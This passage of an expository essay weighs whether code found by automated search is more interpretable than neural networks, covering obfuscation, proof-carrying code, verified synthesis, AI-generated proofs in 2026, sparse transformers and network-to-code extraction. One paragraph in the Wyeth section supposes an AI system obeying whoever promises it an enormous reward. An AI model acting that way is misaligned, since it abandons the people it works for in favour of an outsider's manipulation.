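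For other machines, a particular set of axioms cannot settle whether they ever stop. One with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that ZF cannot prove that this machine runs forever unless ZF is contradictory. In November 2026 an amateur researcher used GPT-6 Astra to find a machine with only 192 states that does the same for another set of axioms, New Foundations, according to a wiki report quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). Stronger axioms may still settle such cases. These machines are exceptional because people designed them to be hard, whereas Antihydra turned up in a systematic search.

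### Code made to reveal nothing

Some code is hard to understand because somebody scrambled it on purpose. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues asked whether a tool could rewrite any program so that its text reveals nothing beyond what people could learn by running it. They proved that no tool can do this for every program. Their counterexample is a program that outputs a secret only when someone enters code that does the same job as the program itself. Anyone who has the scrambled text can get the secret by entering that text, but someone who can only run the program has no such code to enter.

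Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no feasible computation should be able to tell which one a scrambled text came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this, provided that four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One is solving a large set of linear equations, some of which are wrong. Nobody has proved that any of the four is hard, and the exponential time hypothesis was also a widely used assumption until October 2026.

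Code can meet this guarantee and still be readable, as superoptimizers show. Suppose a search always returned the first, in some fixed order, of the shortest programs for a function. Its output would depend only on the function and not on the program it started from, so the search would meet the guarantee perfectly, apart from the time it takes. Yet Massalin explained the program that a superoptimizer found for signum in a paragraph. Scrambled code reveals no more than the clearest program of the same size that does the same job, but for some functions that program reveals quite a lot.

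A program's owner can prove facts about it even after thoroughly scrambling its code. If the owner proves that the original program never outputs 7, and that the scrambling never changes what a program computes, then the scrambled version never outputs 7 either. Someone who has only the scrambled code may have no practical way to find this out. What people can prove about a program therefore depends partly on what they know about how it was made.

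### Building programs so that proof is easy

Engineers who need a secure system usually avoid these difficulties by restricting how people may build it, instead of accepting any design and trying to prove it secure afterwards. For example, a programmer who wants a loop to stop can write one that runs a fixed number of times, while somebody who has to prove that an unknown binary stops may find that it contains a problem like Antihydra, a Turing machine whose halting is an open question.

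The Linux kernel loads an eBPF program, a small piece of code that users can add to a running system, only if a checker can confirm that it is safe. The checker goes through the program's possible paths and looks for endless loops or access to forbidden memory. Some of the rejected programs are harmless, and programmers have to rewrite them in a form that the checker can verify.

A restricted language doesn't make every question decidable, though. Imagine a language in which every loop has a limit that the program sets before the loop begins, so that every program stops. Someone can still write this:

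```
def h(x):
    run P for x steps, ignoring anything it outputs
    if P has stopped: return 7
    return 0
```

This function always finishes, but it outputs 7 for some x exactly when P eventually stops. So no algorithm can determine, for every program in the language, whether it ever outputs 7. The restriction guarantees one property and makes others easier to prove in typical cases. A synthesizer can likewise restrict its search to programs that have simple loops or whose parts each come with an invariant.

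The restriction can also exclude good programs. A ban on loops would have ruled out Neri's 14-instruction routine for sorting three numbers, the shortest one mentioned earlier. It is less clear how far the approach extends to programs that must contain a lot of knowledge about the world. That question is part of a wider dispute about neural networks.

### Attaching a proof to code that nobody reads

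When a search improves an existing program, the old version can serve as the specification. For code without loops, a solver builds a formula that can be true only if some input makes the two versions give different outputs. Any values that make it true form a counterexample, and if there are none, the programs are equivalent. Loops are harder because the prover usually needs an invariant linking the two programs' states. A checker comparing f with the faulty version that starts from 2 could stop at the input 1, for which f returns 1 and the faulty version returns 0.

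STOKE used a theorem prover to check its random rewrites. In 2023 Joel Kuepper and colleagues went further with CryptOpt, which makes random changes to the assembly code of encryption routines and keeps the faster versions. It then compares the result with the original using an equivalence checker that the team had proved correct in Coq. Someone who doesn't understand the new code can still run it with confidence that it computes the same function as the original. But the new code will also have any mistakes in the function that the original computes.

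Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, doesn't need an earlier version of the program. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the code with a proof that it follows the policy. The user's computer works out from the instructions what needs to be proved, then checks that the supplied proof proves it. Finding the proof may take a long time, but checking it took only milliseconds in their first experiments. If someone tampers with the code, the proof will fail the check unless the changed code is also safe. The user needs to trust only the checker, so it doesn't matter whether the supplier was a person, an enumerator or a language model.

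Language models can now write code and its proof together. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language with largely automatic proofs, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that leaves more of the work to the author. These results are now old. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's and OpenAI's November 2026 proofs of a central conjecture about algebraic computation both came with Lean versions. The report on the 192-state machine describes Claude Fable 5.2 turning GPT-6 Astra's informal argument into Lean very efficiently. Models can also reuse earlier proofs about software, as they do in VeriBase, a system that builds a library of code and theorems. Proving that code meets a specification is therefore much easier than it was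 a year ago, at least when someone has already written a good specification.

### Somebody has to read the specification

The formal specification of f requires its result b to satisfy both b² ≤ n and n < (b + 1)². Without the first condition, a program that returns n would pass, because n is always less than (n + 1)². Similarly, a sorting specification that requires only an ordered result would accept a program that always returns an empty list. Nothing in a search favors the intended program over others that meet the specification, and the useless program may well be the shortest.

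Even the full specification of f doesn't mention running time, and f needs a billion rounds for an input of 10¹⁸. An encryption routine might return the right answer but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which can let an attacker work out the key. People can often state requirements like these formally and prove that the code meets them, but the proof doesn't cover requirements that nobody thought of.

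In the best cases, reading the specification is far less work than reading everything else. The Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value has nearly 38,000 lines, including imported proofs. Blanchard and colleagues put the theorem and the definitions it uses in a separate file of 121 lines, with comments, which a reader can follow without knowing Coq. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to check only that file. Coq experts also examined the proof to make sure it didn't exploit a bug in Coq.

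Ordinary software seldom has a short specification. In 2009, Gerwin Klein's team proved the correctness of the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Its main specification has about 4,900 lines. Much business software would need an even longer specification relative to its code, because its rules are mostly special cases. If an invoicing program waits 30 days before sending a reminder, its specification has to include that number, and no prover can check whether it should have been 14.

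A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside it. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, some of which caused servers to crash or return wrong results. The bugs came from such assumptions, mostly about how the verified parts connected with unverified ones.

A language model could also write the specification. On VERINA, a 2025 benchmark, the best model wrote correct and complete specifications for 51% of tasks in a single attempt. Newer models should do much better. Even so, only the people who want the program can confirm that a specification matches what they want, and they have to understand the specification to do so.

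### Mathematics that computers checked first

Mathematics is close to an ideal case for checking a proof without understanding it. Mathematicians stated the famous conjectures long ago and have studied them for years, so there is little doubt about what a proof has to show. In 2026, models produced machine-checked proofs of many of them much faster than people could read the proofs.

On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results, some with proofs checked in Lean. The next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by any human yet. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can approximate the solution even slightly better than current methods do, unless P = NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked towards a proof for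 many years and was about as well prepared to read it as anyone.

Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, according to messages that Aaronson published on the blog *Shtetl-Optimized*. The paper didn't explain why the earlier work it cited could be used despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. When Moshkovitz asked the Astra model for the main properties of one construction, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. The proof relied on a new recursive code that resembled neither of the standard ones, which Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness". Moshkovitz still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. The paper was hard to read partly because of bad writing, which people can fix, and partly because it used a concept that had no name or history, like the functions that DreamCoder invents.

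Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, had already objected to this way of working. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, was published on the blog of one of the signatories (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually brought new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists warn that companies could damage the field by mass-producing answers of "true" or "false" without that work, even though the answers were meant to enrich it.

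The objection is about usefulness as well as satisfaction. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. The same difficulty affects synthesized software, because someone who doesn't understand a problem is likely to specify the wrong program.

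Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of understanding and proof have always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades and thousands of pages and that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen suggests that interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take a whole community. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects one person to understand everything, but people wrote each part of the classification, so at least someone understood each part at the time. People had not yet begun trying to understand most of the October results.

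In one case people did the work before they published. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist. The new algorithm may therefore be little or no faster in practice, and much of its value lies in the ideas.

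Khanna and colleagues write, in a passage Aaronson quotes, that those ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The model was GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers contributed very little to the ideas. They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it, which resembles what Nikoleit and colleagues did with FunSearch's programs. Verifying and simplifying this one algorithm took three specialists, whereas OpenAI had released 372 results in a single day.

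## Whether a large program is easier to understand than a neural network

People who call programs easier to understand than neural networks often compare a human-written program with a trained network. The program contains names its author chose and reflects the author's plans, so it would probably be easier to understand even if the program format itself didn't help. A fairer comparison would use a program and a network that do the same task equally well and were both produced by automated search.

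The two formats can also overlap. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy for it, which is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. With clearer names, it calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

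```
left  =  0.969 * position - 30.830 * velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205 * position + 22.592 * velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763 * position +  8.237 * velocity + 0.054
```

This short program is also a neural network with one layer. A reader can work out what it does by trying some values. Near the bottom of the valley, where the position is −0.5, it pushes left if the car is moving left at more than about 0.009 units per step. Otherwise it pushes right, except close to top speed, when it coasts. The car therefore rocks back and forth and gains height. The original code calls the inputs `s[0]` and `s[1]`, so someone who didn't know what they stood for would see only arithmetic.

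### How much work the names do

The AI researcher John Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic models owe most of their apparent clarity to the names of their parts. He uses a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret, but the calculations don't use the words in it. The same diagram could show how the season affects a bedroom's temperature and a person's exercise, which both affect sleep and then the next day's work. Replacing the words with random strings would leave the calculations unchanged, but the reader would have to work out what each part stands for.

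Wentworth holds that interpretability is about finding out what a system's parts track, and that researchers face the same problem with a program as when they look for a neuron that responds to trees. They still have to check that a part named `tree` tracks trees, as McDermott's warning about wishful names implies. Wentworth sees an advantage in neural networks' lack of labels, which makes it obvious that people don't know what the parts track.

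This is a good argument against the idea that symbols carry their own meaning, but its notion of interpretation is narrow. A reader of the function f may know that n is a number and b is a count and still not see the square root. Conversely, a decompiler can recover the loop and the multiplication from a shopping-basket function with no names, and a reader learns something from them without knowing what the numbers represent.

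A commenter on Wentworth's post adds that people can also build an interpretable neural network by choosing a meaning for each neuron and setting the weights by hand. On this view, models become opaque because a machine learned them, and symbolic models seem clearer mainly because people usually design them. A program found by blind search would then be no easier to understand than a trained network.

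### Five unlabelled parts or a trillion

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title was too strong. In another comment on the post, Byrnes compares a symbolic model that needs five unlabelled parts for some job with a neural network that needs 5,000. The symbolic model is obviously easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the symbolic model may still be literally easier to interpret, but in practice nobody can interpret either.

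The ratio between the two models is 1,000 in both cases, so it alone doesn't settle the question. At one second per part, a person could look at 5,000 parts in under an hour and a half, while a trillion would take about 32,000 years. Counting parts is only a rough guide, though, because some parts are much harder to understand than others. Readers couldn't understand the three-line packing rule c14, while the longer c12 reduced to two thresholds.

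A researcher who works on probabilistic programming (writing models of uncertain events as programs) replied that designers choose the building blocks a search may use. In 2019, Feras Saad and colleagues built a system that models data recorded over time with programs that combine parts such as a steady trend or a repeating cycle. A reader can tell whether a program treats sales as seasonal by checking whether it contains a cycle, even if every variable has a meaningless name. But combinations of meaningful building blocks aren't always meaningful. A library-learning system can start with sums and lengths and end up with a function for "one more than the average".

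Another reply to Wentworth is that people who build a system around a known rule of probability know from the start how it reasons. If researchers discovered that a neural network was applying such a rule to an enormous table of causes and effects, they would count it as great progress, even if they could not explain the table.

Byrnes accepts that these methods work for small models, such as a model of handwritten characters. But a search for a model of the whole world might return something a billion times more complicated, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could automatically put English labels on the intuitions a leading physicist uses. The probabilistic-programming researcher responded with examples of large symbolic models that are useful and fairly interpretable, including the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator.

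People wrote those systems, so they don't fit the comparison. Coding agents can now write software on that scale, with sensible names and modules, as OpenAI's million-line product shows. This somewhat weakens the doubt about labels. But the agents mostly write the kinds of software that people already knew how to write. Nobody seems to have used them to write an ordinary program that does what their own networks do.

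### Where the knowledge has to go

Another argument is that any system that predicts human writing well will be complicated. People write about almost everything, so the system has to contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, whether it stores that knowledge in matrices of numbers or in something else.

In a comment on Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Byrnes describes a dilemma for anyone hoping to build a general AI out of legible code. If the code itself contains facts such as "tyres are usually black", it will be far too long for anyone to read, because the world has so many facts and exceptions. If it doesn't, the code must define a method that learns them. That method may be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and what GPT-3 learned is still hard to understand.

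Wyeth supports a similar view with a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. It says that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence) must be about that complex itself. Given any computable predictor of zeros and ones, one can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every symbol wrong, so it never learns the sequence. But a program that generates the sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions. Every predictor therefore fails to learn some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

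The theorem applies to predictors that can learn every sequence of a given complexity, which is more than predicting human text requires. It also concerns only the predictor's length. A telephone directory with a million entries is complex in this sense because no short rule generates the numbers, yet anyone can look up an entry and correct it without affecting the others. The argument from the task therefore shows that a program with a large network's knowledge would be long, but not that it would be as tangled as the network. Single neurons in ordinary networks often respond to several unrelated things, which nothing about the world seems to require.

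In one thought experiment, a huge team of skilled programmers writes ChatGPT by hand in tidy Python. The program would play chess with a chess engine and write poems with a routine for finding rhymes. It would also have a list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changed that entry to Canada, penguins would appear in its poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. No one could read the whole program, but people could find and change any particular fact.

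Nobody knows whether a conventional program could do what language models can do. The closest attempt was Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down common sense as logical rules. It accumulated millions of rules over several decades but never came close to matching language models.

Researchers can edit facts in networks too, but less reliably. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A year later Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often failed to carry over to related facts. The imaginary Python program does better because its programmers chose to store each fact once. Code doesn't guarantee this, and coding agents often write a second version of a function that already exists. A search that selects only for test results doesn't favor programs that keep a fact in one place, or that write it down at all. The packing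 rules, for example, have thresholds that appear nowhere in their code.

### A simple learner with a complicated result

People could perhaps understand the method that learns a system's contents, even if the contents have to be complicated. Wyeth suspects that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn, modify itself and eventually look like noise. One reason is that the code for training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is fairly simple, but the network it produces is complicated. Another is that perfectly compressed information looks random, as with the shortest programs discussed earlier. Large systems are unlikely to be perfectly compressed, however, and Wyeth calls the essay intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

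Evolutionary search offers a small example. FunSearch's method is easy to understand, but knowing it didn't help Herrmann and Pallez explain c14.

Wyeth also doubts that a short starting algorithm makes a system safer. Engineers know that a language model's first stage of training rewards accurate prediction of text, but they can't tell from this what the trained model will try to do. A commenter on the essay replies that people who understand a design can rule out particular failures. For example, an AI system might obey someone who promises it an enormous reward, because even a tiny chance of getting it seems worthwhile. A designer could prevent this by limiting the probabilities the system may assign. This resembles restricting how engineers build a program so that they can prove things about it, and both methods cover only the failures that the designer thought of.

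### Explaining a single decision

Computer scientists have proved that questions about a model are easier to answer in some formats than in others. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied models that take yes-or-no features as input and give a yes-or-no answer, such as a system that accepts or rejects articles for a journal. The writer of a rejected article might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted, or which few features guarantee rejection regardless of the rest.

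The researchers compared three formats. A decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, and in this study it tests each feature at most once on any path. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No known method is fast for the other entries, and most experts expect that none exists.

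| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | probably harder than NP |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

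In a linear model, each feature moves the total by a fixed amount, so the quickest way to reverse a decision is to change the most influential features first. This shortcut fails in a network, where the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

These results hold for models of a given size, but a matched comparison needs models that do the same job. For example, a model might have to tell whether every row and every column in a 100 by 100 grid of lights has exactly one light on. A fairly small network can do this by counting the lights in each row and column. A decision diagram that works down the rows has to keep track of which columns already have a light, and after 50 rows there are about 10²⁹ possible sets of such columns. Mathematicians have proved that testing the lights in a different order doesn't prevent this growth. The diagram would be too large to store, so a fast method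 for diagrams wouldn't help.

The table doesn't cover ordinary programs. A program can contain a neural network, so these questions are at least as hard for programs in general, and Rice's theorem implies that some questions about programs have no general method. Restricted formats such as decision diagrams have the theoretical advantage, and code has it only when its structure is similarly restricted. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that ease of computation is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions involve people.

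### Programs that play games

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed replacing network policies with programs in a high-level language, on the grounds that people could interpret and verify the programs more easily. Its method first trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved like the network. Many similar systems followed. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), Bashir, Bowling and Lelis noted that researchers usually showed a few programs and claimed these were interpretable without testing the claim systematically.

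Bashir and colleagues tested programs that play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. In a round trip like the one described for function names, GPT-4 explained each program without programming jargon, and a second copy tried to rebuild the program from the explanation. The score was the share of situations in which the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original, in the best of five attempts. The researchers also added lines of code that did not affect how the programs played.

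| | Original program | Some useless lines added | More useless lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 synthesized programs | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 programs by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

For comparison, another program picked at random from the same synthesized set matched the original 73.3% of the time, so after the researchers had added 23 useless lines, GPT-4's explanations were no better than a random pick on this measure. Evolved programs often contain useless code without anyone adding it. The synthesized programs also scored lower than the human ones before any additions, though the two groups used different languages. The study didn't test human readers, and current models would probably do better than GPT-4, so the decline is more informative than the scores.

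Kohler and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison because they included networks. They fitted about 40,000 small policies to imitate large trained networks that could play games or control simulated robots. The small policies were linear formulas like the one for Mountain Car, two kinds of decision tree, and very small networks. They then wrote each policy out as plain, step-by-step Python. They measured how long it took to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

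Under both measures, the best format varied from task to task. Trees were quicker than networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a network could take up less text than a tree with a similar number of parameters. By either measure, a network offered the best balance between performance and reading effort on a moon-landing game, while a tree did on Pong. No small policy in any format could solve Seaquest, a game that represents each situation with 180 numbers. Kohler and colleagues did not test human readers, and a dense formula like c14 would probably score well on both measures.

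Developers of these systems often avoid the problem of size by keeping programs small. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a system in which deeper programs can express better scheduling policies, but its developers limited the depth to four, partly because people find large programs hard to understand.

### Turning a network into code

Translating a neural network into code would make it clear if code were inherently clearer than a network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Opening the AI black box* with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory. Their system, MIPS, looks for whole numbers or bits in a trained network's memory, then searches for simple formulas that update them.

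MIPS produced a correct Python program for 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working only from examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Today's language models would probably solve many more, but they would write a new program from the examples, while MIPS recovers the method a particular network uses.

In one task, the network had to add up the last five numbers in a sequence. Michaud and colleagues print two programs extracted for this task, one after simplifying the network and one without that step. In this table, x is the next number in the sequence, and all five variables update at the same time, based on their old values.

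| | Without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

The simplified program is easy to understand. Each variable passes its value to the next, so together they hold the last five numbers. The other program gives the same answers, but its variables hold mixtures of the numbers. After four numbers, for example, b is the sum of all four, with the third counted twice, minus 11. The large constants only cancel one another out.

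The same network can yield either program because its memory has many equivalent forms. A network can mix its stored numbers together and separate them later without changing its output, and training does not favor the unmixed version. Both programs are explicit, came from a search and do the same job perfectly, but only one is legible. The difference came from the simplification step, not from the translation into Python.

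MIPS converted a network that adds binary numbers into the standard method of carrying a bit from each column to the next. Having the network in code brought one clear benefit, because the researchers could then use the verification language Dafny to prove that the program works for numbers of any length. But the networks were tiny, and 16 of the tasks required storing only one number. MIPS also failed when a network's memory was too noisy or used continuous quantities, as large networks generally do.

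### Removing most of the connections

Researchers can also make the network itself easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing nearly all their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

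One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among ten symbols would give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 would give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would write one closing bracket instead of two at the end of a long list, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit.

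Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The team has not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and thinks they are unlikely ever to match the best models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), a follow-up, examined individual weights instead of circuits. The study removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "a word that comes straight after a quotation mark". A weight counted as interpretable only if its best description still worked on new text.

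| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Comparing the two story models is a fair test of sparsity, and the sparse one did about six times better. But even in the best model, roughly 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, much as a maintainer might know which inputs trigger a line of code without knowing why it is there.

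### A chip with nothing hidden

Readers of explicit code have complete information, since they can stop a program at any step and inspect every value. But a study of a computer chip shows that complete information can provide little understanding by itself. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They had an accurate wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that showed the state of each one while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

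"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that removed each transistor in turn from a simulated chip and checked whether three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. Each transistor belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that isn't specific to any game, so a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is not specific to that game.

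Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods found interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information. Yet electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works by studying it in layers, from transistors to logic gates to adders and registers. Those layers exist because people designed the chip that way. A large program found by search may have no such layers.

The experiment also gives reason for caution about research on neural networks, which relies heavily on removing parts and observing the effect. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Gao and colleagues did something similar by testing narrow tasks, so their results are easier to interpret, but they found that only some parts of their circuits had the same meaning across all the training text.

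### What explicit code provides

Code has some advantages over a neural network, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A processor follows each instruction exactly, so anyone who traces a function call such as f(10) without a mistake will get the machine's answer. Tracing a large network by hand is impractical, and its output can vary slightly between runs because graphics processors round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order.

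A maintainer can also change one line of a program and know that every other line is unchanged, whereas retraining a network usually shifts a large share of its weights. The change may still have effects elsewhere, as it would in c14, where a bin's score depends on its neighbour. Programs also consist of discrete parts, so people can use tools such as debuggers and theorem provers on them. Provers exist for neural networks too, but Kohler and colleagues found that the time needed to verify a property of even very small networks rose steeply with size.

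Code doesn't automatically have accurate names, separate modules or a single place for each fact. Developers can try to get these properties by rewarding them in the search that produces the code, just as they can train a neural network to have few connections. In OpenAI's experiments, though, networks trained that way needed much more compute to run.

Nobody seems to have published a matched comparison of the two at large scale. No synthesized program performs as well as the best language networks, so researchers would have to begin with a smaller task, perhaps a game with a few dozen inputs. They could give some people the program and others the network, along with the best tools for each, and ask everyone to predict its behaviour in new situations and make a specified change. A third group should get the program without its names, so that the experiment can separate the benefit of code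 from the benefit of names.
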